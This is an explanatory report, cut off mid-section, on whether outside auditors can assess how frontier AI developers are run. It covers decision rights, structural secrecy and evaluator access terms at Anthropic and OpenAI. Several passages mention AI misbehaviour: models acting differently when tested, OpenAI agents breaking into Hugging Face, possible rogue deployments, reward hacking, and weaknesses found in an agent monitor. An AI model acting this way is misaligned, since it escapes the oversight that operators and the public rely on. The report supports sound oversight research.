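# Whether external auditors can understand and assess the internal organisation of frontier AI developers

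## What an audit of an AI developer's organisation has to find out

An organisational audit is an outside assessment of how a company makes decisions, passes on information and follows its own rules, rather than a test of its products. Aviation, nuclear power and finance have long used these audits. They are new at frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models or ones close to them, and the audit methods are still unsettled.

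Many frontier AI developers publish a safety framework, a policy that states which risks the company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. The policy can protect people only if someone has the authority to hold back a release, an engineer's warning reaches that person in time, and the company follows the policy even when doing so costs money. These conditions do not appear in the policy, so an external auditor, meaning any outside body that examines a company and reports a judgement on it, would have to look inside the company to check them. It is an open question whether an auditor can learn enough about a developer's internal organisation to do this.

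### Why testing the model does not answer the question

Most outside scrutiny of AI developers focuses on their models. Outside assessors, usually called evaluators in the industry, give a model questions or scenarios and analyse the responses. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very difficult to make sure results hold outside the test. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave differently. Even a flawless test of a released model would miss much of the danger.

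A developer can train a model and use it internally long before releasing it to customers. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) identified three unreleased models at Anthropic whose training ended between July and October 2026. Staff who used the most capable internal model rated themselves, on average, about twelve times as productive as they would have been without AI. A tester with access only to Anthropic's public products could not have examined any of the three models. In-house work can also do harm directly. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out long tasks with software tools) had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation in July.

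Weak security is a separate problem, because a thief who copies a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves) can run the model without the filters around the public version. People may also make bad decisions despite having good evidence. A safety team may find a fault and be overruled, or accept a narrower test to keep the launch date.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue from risks like these that auditors should treat the company as a whole as the most important level of analysis. Their central concept is the abstraction error, a wrong conclusion that comes from treating a part of the company, or a simplified picture of it, as sufficient for judging the whole. The auditor's finding about the part may be perfectly correct. They describe four ways in which it can still mislead:

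- Developers run many models at once, including research prototypes, previews for partners and custom versions for particular customers. An auditor may find the flagship product well controlled and miss a riskier system elsewhere.
- A model's behaviour depends on its standing instructions, its filters and the tools it may use. An engineer who relaxes one filter can make last month's finding obsolete without touching the model.
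- Safe components can form an unsafe assembly. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still contribute to harm when software chains many of its actions together.
- A company may guard its public interface well and leave its training infrastructure or weight storage comparatively exposed. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

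All four stem from the temptation, familiar to auditors in any industry, to examine what is easiest to read instead of what carries the most risk. The proposed remedy is for lead auditors to combine three views of a company: its models and systems, its computing hardware, and its governance. The hardware matters because a large unannounced training run will show up as unexplained use of computing power. Governance matters partly because an auditor who knows who produced a document, and under what incentives, can judge how far to trust it.

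The argument is sound, but it rests mostly on reasoning, supported by comparisons with other industries and an analysis of how AI companies operate. The paper had little record of company-level audits to draw on, since its survey of the field, as of December 2025, found comparatively little attention to risk governance or to safety culture, the shared habits and expectations that decide how people in an organisation treat risk. Several of its more than forty authors also work at bodies that carry out or promote such assessments, including METR and Brundage's own AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. The paper also concedes that the company level is hard to reach in practice.

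### Audits and neighbouring kinds of work

A reader who mistakes a two-week model test for an audit will trust the company more than the evidence allows. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR corrected this impression of its own work, stating that nobody should consider it to have audited OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. It had worked under nondisclosure agreements, in informal pilots or research collaborations that did not provide meaningful oversight.

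A model evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do. In a predeployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) tested the model through an API on five tasks over ten business days. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. It stated that the work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in the company's policies.

A compliance review compares what a company did or claimed with a written rule. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is close to this. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because a company's models may pose little risk even when the company misapplies its own threshold.

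An organisational audit also covers conduct for which nobody has written a rule. The closest examples so far assess one kind of risk rather than a whole company. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed the danger from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with more direct access to non-public information than earlier outside evaluators had received. It concluded that these agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, meaning agents running outside the company's control, but could not have made them highly robust. This conclusion concerns both the agents and the conditions under which the four companies let them work.

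Government supervision rests on public authority. Banking regulators, for example, place examiners inside large banks to catch risk-taking that could threaten the public. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic explained its own arrangement with outside evaluators by comparing it to bank supervision, and admitted that the comparison was imperfect. One difference is that Anthropic picks its evaluators, whereas the regulator decides which examiners to send to a bank.

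Consulting firms such as Accenture, which helps businesses and governments adopt AI, serve their clients. AI developers also hire outsiders for technical help of this sort. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes assessors who design a specialised test or add capacity in a busy period, and who are less concerned with judging the developer's claims. The report excluded broader auditing and compliance with regulation, so the Forum members' shared account of third-party work, at least in 2025, did not cover assessing a developer's organisation.

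Few bodies do any of this. NPR obtained an estimate that the whole evaluation field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR has had the deepest access to a developer. Since October 2026, six of its employees have had office space, company hardware and broad access to internal systems at Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Donations fund METR, which accepts no payment for its assessments but takes access and tokens (free use of the models) from AI companies, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Redwood Research works mainly on keeping AI systems under human control and has lent staff to METR's work. AVERI concentrates on how audits should be done. SecureBio, a nonprofit, tests what models know about biology and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk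 report.

Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the other partnership through which Anthropic plans to embed evaluators. These outside assessors would work inside the company for weeks or longer, with access close to an employee's. Anthropic pays for this work, although Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's AI tools to other firms under a separate business arrangement, so the same company is a consultant, commercial partner and evaluator.

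### The things an auditor must learn

An audit starts with the formal structure because information about it is the easiest to obtain. The auditor needs the organisation chart, the reporting lines, the committees and their members, and the board's role. Brundage and colleagues place these documents, along with interviews about reporting lines, at the lowest of their AI Assurance Levels, a proposed four-step scale of how much confidence an audit gives. The auditor can use the chart to decide whom to question and to find gaps, such as a risk that two departments each believe the other one handles, but not to tell whether the people on it have any power.

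An audit has to establish who holds which decision rights, meaning who can start an activity, who can stop it, and who can overrule the person who stopped it. These activities include releases, large training runs, the use of a new model inside the company, and letting agents change code without review. The right to overrule deserves the closest look, because a veto that the chief executive can set aside is only a recommendation. Anthropic has a responsible scaling officer, an office named after its safety framework, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* identifies the holder as Sam McCandlish, a co-founder. A co-founder may find it easier than a hired manager to halt a launch, but may also have more to lose by doing so. An auditor can't tell from the title whether either is true, and would have to ask what happened the last time the officer and the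 product side disagreed.

An officer with full authority can still fail if nobody tells them about a problem. The auditor therefore has to trace how information travels from the people who first notice a problem to the people who can act on it, and find out what gets lost on the way. Brundage and colleagues apply two lessons from aviation to AI: near-misses are often early signs of an eventual failure, and staff report problems effectively only where the reporting channel is structurally independent and protects them from retaliation. At an AI developer, the evidence includes escalation logs and reports of past incidents. An empty log may mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody thought it worthwhile to report a problem.

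Incentives and resources explain much of what people do with the authority and information they have. Brundage and colleagues describe a structural conflict of interest in which a developer pursues speed and market position while also deciding whether its own system is too risky to release. They mention internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. The auditor can look for this pressure in how many days a team had for its tests, how much computing power it received, how many of its posts are vacant, and what its managers earn bonuses for. Outside events also change these incentives. METR finished its assessment of Anthropic's research while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, possibly in the largest offering ever, as NDTV noted.

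Last, the auditor must compare practice with the written rules. Brundage and colleagues reserve this for their second assurance level, at which the auditor reads release checklists and decision records and interviews staff in several departments about how they make decisions in practice. This takes the most work of any item on the list because the auditor has to follow actual cases from beginning to end. The other items depend on it, since documents alone can't confirm that an organisation chart is accurate or that a veto or reporting channel works.

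### What is different about AI developers

Most of that list would serve for a hospital or an airline. AI developers add some difficulties of their own.

An AI developer's internal arrangements change quickly. OpenAI announced a team for controlling AI systems much smarter than people in July 2023 and dissolved it in May 2024. An auditor who began with that team's reporting lines might have finished after it was gone. Brundage and colleagues class governance and safety culture among the slower-moving parts of a company, suited to periodic deep assessment, whereas software can change within days. That is probably right for culture but less obviously right for teams and duties. The models that the rules cover also change. METR's study of Anthropic ran from mid-August to late October 2026, and the company finished training three internal models between July and October.

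Auditors also have few settled standards to apply. A financial auditor checks accounts against rules that the audited company did not write. At an AI developer, the most detailed rules on catastrophic risk are often in the company's own safety framework, so a finding of full compliance may mean only that the company set itself an easy task. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which announced the work with Faculty, acknowledged that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Several evaluation organisations have adopted a voluntary standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for evaluators and covers conflicts of interest, but it does not define a well-run AI company.

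An audit also has to find out how much of the work AI agents do. METR judged that human researchers still direct the work at Anthropic, with AI acting largely as a research assistant, but it saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. Organisational audits traditionally assume that people make the decisions and can explain them afterwards, but an engineer may be unable to say why an agent changed a piece of code, and an agent may have written the record of the change. Organisation charts leave out agents, even though their permissions amount to decision rights. The systems that monitor the agents become part of the company's internal controls, so the auditor has to test them as they would test a rule that two people must sign a large payment.

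### How an outsider can misread a company

An auditor may collect everything on the list and still misunderstand the organisation, even if every document is authentic and every employee is honest. Two ideas from the sociology of organisations explain how this can happen.

John Meyer and Brian Rowan, in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), argued that organisations in the same field come to have similar formal structures because they adopt the departments, policies and procedures that outsiders regard as proper. Organisations do this because these structures bring legitimacy and support, whether or not they help with the work. The accepted procedures often fit the work badly or conflict with one another, so organisations keep the formal rules in place for outsiders while members do the job in whatever way succeeds. This gap between rules and practice is called decoupling. It need not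 be cynical, as staff may sincerely value a policy but never consult it on a busy day.

Auditors have a particular reason to worry about decoupling, because Meyer and Rowan expected inspection itself to become ceremonial. An organisation that depends on appearing well run has a strong incentive to show inspectors what they expect to see. In an AI developer, investors, governments and evaluators look for a safety framework, a risk committee and a named officer. These may be effective, but their presence is weak evidence of that, since a company that wanted only the legitimacy would set up the same ones. An auditor who scores companies on the completeness of their paperwork may therefore reward the wrong one, because a small team with few documents may stop unsafe work more reliably than a large one with a policy for everything.

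Diane Vaughan developed the idea of structural secrecy in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of how NASA came to launch the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. The term describes how division of labour and hierarchy keep information from people who need it, without anyone intending to hide it. Specialists in one unit cannot follow the technical language of another. Each layer of management shortens the reports it receives before passing them up, and tends to cut doubts and qualifications first. Senior people receive far more documents than they can read, so they rely on summaries in which the problem appears to be under control. A director and an engineer three levels below her may therefore both be honest when she says no serious concern reached her and he says he raised one.

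An external auditor usually begins with senior staff and summary documents, where the most detail has already been lost as information moved up the organisation. Even people close to the data may not know what it means. METR saw evidence with several plausible readings when it studied Anthropic's research, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records significant uncertainty among researchers at both organisations. An auditor who assumes that the company has complete knowledge, and either shares or conceals it, will misunderstand such a case.

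Decoupling and structural secrecy can both occur without anyone lying, so checking whether statements are true will not expose them. An auditor can detect decoupling by comparing the rule with particular cases. To detect structural secrecy, the auditor has to ask people at different levels about the same event and see where their accounts differ.

### What outsiders can see

Insiders, too, can overlook problems in their organisation, and Vaughan's book is also the best-known account of how this happens. NASA's engineers saw damage to the shuttle's seals on one flight after another, judged it acceptable each time, and came to see it as normal, though it had alarmed them at first. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. People who join a company after such a shift learn to see the new practice as normal. An outsider has not gone through this process and may ask why anyone accepts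 the damage at all.

Brundage and colleagues make a related point about groupthink, in which members of a close team censor their own doubts and explain warnings away together. They add that an auditor who works with several developers can compare them, which no employee can do. Someone who has seen a competitor manage without a practice is less likely to regard it as unavoidable, even if everyone in the company does. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts part of this case. It grants that internal teams have deep knowledge of their systems, while outsiders may bring fresh perspectives and find issues.

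There is some evidence from work at AI developers that newcomers can notice what insiders miss. In 2026 one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents for misbehaviour. METR reports that they found a number of novel vulnerabilities, although OpenAI's staff presumably knew the system far better. METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the early warning threshold is another example, though there METR reached a different judgement rather than discovering something new. Both cases concern technical controls or the interpretation of data, so they don't show whether a newcomer would be as quick to notice an ignored veto or a frightened safety team at an AI developer. The support for that claim comes from other industries.

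Outside reviewers are of little use without access. McCandlish argued, in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that reviewers form a clearer picture the more access they have. He has an interest in saying so, because his company had just received credit for its openness, but the claim is consistent with METR's experience. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, METR relied on internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees, none of which a model test would have supplied. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between what evaluators understand about the company's systems and what the company understands.

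An auditor who comes to know a company as well as its employees do may also come to see it as they do. In AI, the two groups tend to be close already. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with those they assess. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with staff of AI companies, and that some of the people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with such staff.

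## What auditors may see, and who decides

METR's six employees have desks at Anthropic because Anthropic invited them. Nearly all outside access to frontier AI developers depends on an invitation like this, under a contract that the public rarely sees. Brundage and colleagues note that developers negotiate these contracts one by one and can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. An auditor must therefore negotiate with the company for the access needed to check, for example, whether a safety officer's veto works.

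### What a developer can grant

Brundage and colleagues think an auditor may need non-public material, including model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. How much an auditor needs depends on the scope of the audit and how certain its conclusion has to be.

Models and training records are of limited use for judging how a company makes decisions, although an auditor can compare them with what managers believe about the system. Governance records, such as board minutes and release approvals, contain the official account of who decided what. Figures on budgets and computing power are valuable because they are hard to misrepresent. For example, an auditor can compare the computing power a safety team requested with what it received. Auditors can learn what nobody wrote down by interviewing staff, and they can watch decisions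 being made by attending meetings, instead of reconstructing them later.

How a company opens its records matters as much as which records it opens. If staff prepare a folder of documents, the auditor sees what they thought was relevant. An auditor who can log in to the code and the internal messaging system can look for records that staff overlooked or chose to leave out. Even a cooperative company may hand over an incomplete set. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that when METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI, they received a fuller set of transcripts only on their third visit, after they had pointed out gaps. A less expert team might not have noticed the gaps.

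Only an auditor working at the highest AI Assurance Level could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible, so for now every auditor of an AI developer has to rely partly on the company's own account of what it has handed over.

Until recently, developers mostly gave outsiders access to models. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes how, since the launch of GPT-4, the company has let outside teams test early versions of its models before release. For GPT-5, those teams examined subjects such as long autonomous work, deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking. They could do this testing without learning who at OpenAI would read the results.

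Access also depends on time, and companies have given evaluators little of it. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model before release. NPR reported that SecureBio disclosed it had narrowed its assessment and in the end received four. Under the AEF-1 standard, at least 20 business days are often necessary. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model. Such a schedule would hamper an organisational audit more than a model test, because questioning people takes longer than querying software.

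### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced METR's access and a plan to sort its outside evaluators into three tiers, CNA reported. The tiers differ in what evaluators may see and whether they need permission to publish.

Tier 1 is for narrow investigations, and its evaluators need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which had already published a pilot review of an earlier risk report, is in this tier. Anthropic told Reuters that it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the current review. Tier 2 evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic may redact parts of their reports, but they may challenge the redactions in public. Neither Reuters nor UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* named an evaluator in tier 2.

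METR is the only organisation in tier 3. Its six employees have access to internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, the effort to make models act as their developers intend. METR's publication rights resemble those of tier 2. Anthropic has given up any veto over METR's findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction if it does not reveal what the company removed.

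With the same access as the risk teams, METR could still miss a product manager's worry that structural secrecy keeps from those teams. To learn of it, METR would have to use its freedom to talk to people in other departments.

Even METR cannot see three categories of information: customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Customer privacy justifies withholding customer data. A model's architecture, meaning the design of its network, is a valuable secret but has little bearing on who can stop a release. Legal privilege, which protects confidential communication between a company and its lawyers, could hinder an organisational audit more. After a serious incident, the frankest account of what went wrong may be the one that staff gave to the company's lawyers. A company could keep an internal inquiry from its auditors by having lawyers run it. There is no sign that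 Anthropic has done this, but an auditor would want to know which inquiries its lawyers ran.

SecureBio's position is much weaker. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve the reports of new evaluator firms while they learn how its models operate and establish a working relationship. That may be sensible for a technical review, where a newcomer can easily misread the data, but these terms also allow the most pressure on the evaluators with the least standing to resist it. If a tier 1 report contains no criticism, readers can't tell whether the evaluator found nothing to criticise or Anthropic did not approve the criticism.

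### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September 2026 that outside assessors would get employee-like access. Later that month, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported the company's four priority areas and seven principles for assessments, which included time for the company to fix problems before publication. OpenAI also wanted both sides to agree on scope and access before testing starts, according to Reuters. Auditors in any industry agree on a scope beforehand, but this becomes a problem when an auditor finds a lead outside the scope and needs the company's consent to follow it.

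The actual agreements came on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) and sets out protocols on subjects from on-site security to settling disputes.

Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. The team will assess whether training rewards models for undermining their safeguards, whether tests or internal use have produced such behaviour, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. It may examine relevant code, training data and checkpoints (versions of a model saved partway through training), but only for the models, periods and questions that OpenAI has agreed to, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). OpenAI may withhold material for security, intellectual property or technical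 reasons, but it promised not to withhold material merely because it is unfavourable.

OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo's team may talk to. Apollo can suggest candidates, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If an employee outside the approved group approaches the team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may tell readers so. These rules are a nuisance for work on checkpoints and training data, but they would severely limit an organisational audit, because the employee who knows most about an ignored warning is unlikely to be on a list that management drew up.

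The other agreements are narrower still:

- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks on site examining how well OpenAI's own tests pick up deception, manipulation and reward hacking (a model's habit of scoring well without doing the task), according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results. It can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed something broader. A further assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models, awaits agreement on its scope.
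- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, which makes the work closer to technical consulting than to an audit.

Critics soon compared these terms with Altman's promise. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports a complaint from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In the same article, OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams. The magazine discloses that its parent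 company is suing OpenAI, but Apollo and Transluce have themselves published most of the terms it objects to.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but raised the most serious objection for an organisational audit, that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. All four concern models, training or tests. Transluce and OpenAI intend a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, with information on how test results affect decisions to release a model. If it goes ahead, it will be the part of the programme closest to examining how OpenAI works.

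Employees also affect access, because they decide how much to tell auditors, and events at OpenAI may have made them cautious. In October the company dismissed three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account, and outsiders cannot tell who is right from what the two sides have published. Either way, a generous written agreement does little for an auditor if employees think they could lose their jobs for using it.

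### The conditions evaluators have asked for

Evaluators published their own terms before either company had settled its arrangements. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) at its release on 18 September, and the number later passed 200. The Forum is an association of twelve research organisations. The signatories, who include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, set out five conditions:

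1. Evaluators are independent and keep full editorial control. No frontier AI developer owns or governs them or does other significant business with them, and none pays them according to what they find.
2. Each developer embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them report where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings and terms of access. They can speak to the company's board promptly and without a filter, and the company may redact a report only for a limited time and to protect a few critical interests.
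4. The company does not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, whether by lawsuits or by cutting off their funding.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with relevant staff. The only exception is sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

Anthropic's terms for METR come fairly close to meeting the signatories' conditions, but fall short on the fifth. The signatories accept intellectual property as a reason to redact a report, while Anthropic also accepts model architecture as a reason to withhold information from the evaluator. An evaluator who has seen the information can judge whether it changes the conclusion, even if it is redacted from the report. OpenAI meets the condition on using several organisations, but its list of approved employees conflicts with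 the requirement for candid, direct communication.

Access to the board would be especially useful in an organisational audit. If auditors have to report through executives, those executives may soften or withhold findings about themselves.

The fourth condition concerns the company's power to end the relationship. Evaluators who work by invitation know they may not be invited back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access has a downside. METR and Redwood admitted that worry about deterring developers from future cooperation had shaped some of their choices in writing up the Hugging Face incident. This worry can influence evaluators even if no developer threatens them. The signatories ask for protection against lawsuits and for secure funding,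 but they do not ask companies to commit to a minimum period of access, which might have addressed the problem more directly.

Bak-Coleman (2026) thinks the letter's authors do not meet their own standard. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* traces links between AI companies, the Forum's members and charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good. He found that wealthy investors in AI companies fund charities, which fund evaluators, and that staff move among all three. The head of one member organisation, Guidelight, had earlier advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. Bak-Coleman does not show that any of these ties changed a finding, and he argues that the structure matters more than any person's intentions. But his point exposes a gap in the letter. The specific bans in its first condition cover ownership, other business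 and payment by result, while shared donors and past jobs fall only under the looser duty to disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest.

### Why developers hold information back

Two people told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI fear an evaluator's staff could take proprietary information to a rival. The fear is reasonable, because the same few organisations work with several developers, and what an embedded evaluator learns about training methods could be very valuable to a competitor. METR, for example, has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Each additional person with a login also gives attackers another way to break in.

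The same information is often both a trade secret and evidence of risk. A new training method may be a company's main advantage over its rivals and also the reason its models have started to hide mistakes. An auditor who could not examine the method would miss the cause. A company that wanted to conceal the problem could refuse access for the same stated reason as one that only wanted to protect the method.

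Reuters reports that companies and evaluators have discussed safeguards including having employees watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Each measure would make leaks less likely but would hurt an organisational audit. Few employees will criticise their managers while a colleague listens. A ban on working at two developers at once would make it harder for auditors to compare companies, and the field is so small that it would struggle to provide enough auditors.

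A milder solution is to separate teams within one evaluator, as METR has done for some time. As of February 2026, METR sorted information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers on a particular evaluation could see the model's output. Everyone at METR referred to an unreleased model by an animal code name, such as "playful-panda", instead of naming the developer. New employees practised deflecting sensitive questions through mock questioning. Staff logged slips and near-misses, and METR's computers ran only approved software.

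Such measures give a developer good reason to trust METR with its secrets, but they also limit what the public can learn. METR's policy is that staff should not comment on AI companies on the basis of non-public information, and should avoid sweeping comparisons outside official communications. Someone at METR who saw two companies from the inside and thought one far more careless could not simply say so. Keeping project teams apart also makes it harder for anyone at METR to notice such a difference.

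Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on company premises, under a strict nondisclosure agreement. For material too sensitive even for that, an AI system could produce a summary or analysis. Reading on site is the better-tested idea, and it suits governance records because an auditor can study board minutes without taking a copy away. AI summaries carry more risk. In the Hugging Face investigation, the researchers had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or short of key details, as Mother Jones reported. An auditor who could not see the original material could not catch such mistakes.

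Brundage and colleagues point out that companies in other industries routinely open confidential records to financial auditors and potential buyers. A potential buyer may well be a competitor. The comparison supports letting auditors read almost anything, but it is less useful for deciding what they may publish, because a financial auditor normally publishes a short opinion in standard wording, whereas evaluators of AI developers want to publish their evidence.

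### Access by law

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that AI companies can almost dictate terms to evaluators. He said that changing this would take laws that require outside evaluation and specify how extensive it should be. Existing laws do this only in part, and European law does the most.

Article 91 of the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to demand documents and other information from companies that provide general-purpose AI models, the category that includes large language models. Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model if those documents are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate serious risks across the Union. The Commission can require access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. It can also appoint independent experts to do the evaluation,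 so the company does not choose its examiner. It can fine a company that refuses access. These powers took effect in August 2026.

The Commission has stronger powers to examine models than to examine organisations. Before requesting access to a model, it may open a dialogue with the company about its internal testing, safeguards and procedures, which covers part of what an organisational audit needs. But neither article mentions interviews with employees, and an evaluation of the model would not show whether an employee's warning reached the right person.

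The European Union relies on persuasion to get companies to hire their own evaluators. NPR describes outside evaluation under the AI Act as a recommendation, whereas Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, wrote that the accompanying Code of Practice requires it in certain situations. The two accounts are compatible because companies choose whether to sign the code. When the code requires an assessment, the company selects the assessor, who mainly examines the model.

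No federal law in the United States requires an outside audit of an AI developer, but several states have acted or considered acting. Illinois has gone furthest with SB 315, which requires audits from 2028. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state. The act concerns internal organisation, because the protocols describe how a company manages risk, but it does not require developers to hire an auditor. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, will oversee the developers.

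Two California bills from 2025 took other approaches. SB 813, as introduced, would have had the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have been voluntary, and would have helped to protect developers in lawsuits over harm. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors from 2027 and a way for people to report auditors' misconduct, without requiring any developer to undergo an audit.

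A lawsuit can reveal more about a company than any of these measures. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the company's internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. He cited 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face attack. If the case proceeds to discovery, when each side must produce evidence, the state's lawyers will be able to demand internal messages and question executives under oath, which no embedded evaluator can do. But a court case comes after the harm, the lawyers are trying to prove a claim rather than reach a balanced judgement, and much of the evidence may stay sealed.

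The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the least binding arrangement, though it covers the most companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026. They pledged, among other things, to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess their safety practices, which covers the organisation as well as its models. But each company picks its own auditor, and the signatories left open how the reviews would work and when they would begin. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu* notes that it has no enforcement mechanism.

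OpenAI cites its November agreements as part of keeping this pledge, which shows that a company can present a programme this narrow as compliance. In September, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also publicly called for embedded evaluators, and Google and Meta had shared non-public information with METR earlier in the year. Neither the calls nor the accord commits their companies to terms as specific as those Anthropic gave METR.

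About a month after the signing, researchers from 34 countries, including Hinton, said voluntary commitments were not enough. They asked for a new body to set safety standards for the whole industry and keep a register of serious incidents. Around the same time, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the AI Act was adequate to manage the risk from uncontrolled systems.

Governments can help auditors get access to AI models, but they can also block access that a developer is willing to give. Until late October 2026, the Trump administration blocked American companies from giving Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, early access to their systems. When the administration lifted the block, the institute could resume testing models for safety before their release, TVN24 reported.

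## Reading records and tracing decisions

An auditor who has gained access, by contract or by law, usually starts with documents. The company can produce them without taking many people away from their work, and most were written before anyone knew an auditor would read them. Their main weakness is that staff write some of them only to prove that a process took place. An auditor can partly overcome this through decision tracing, which means following one decision through several kinds of records and checking whether they agree.

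### Following one decision

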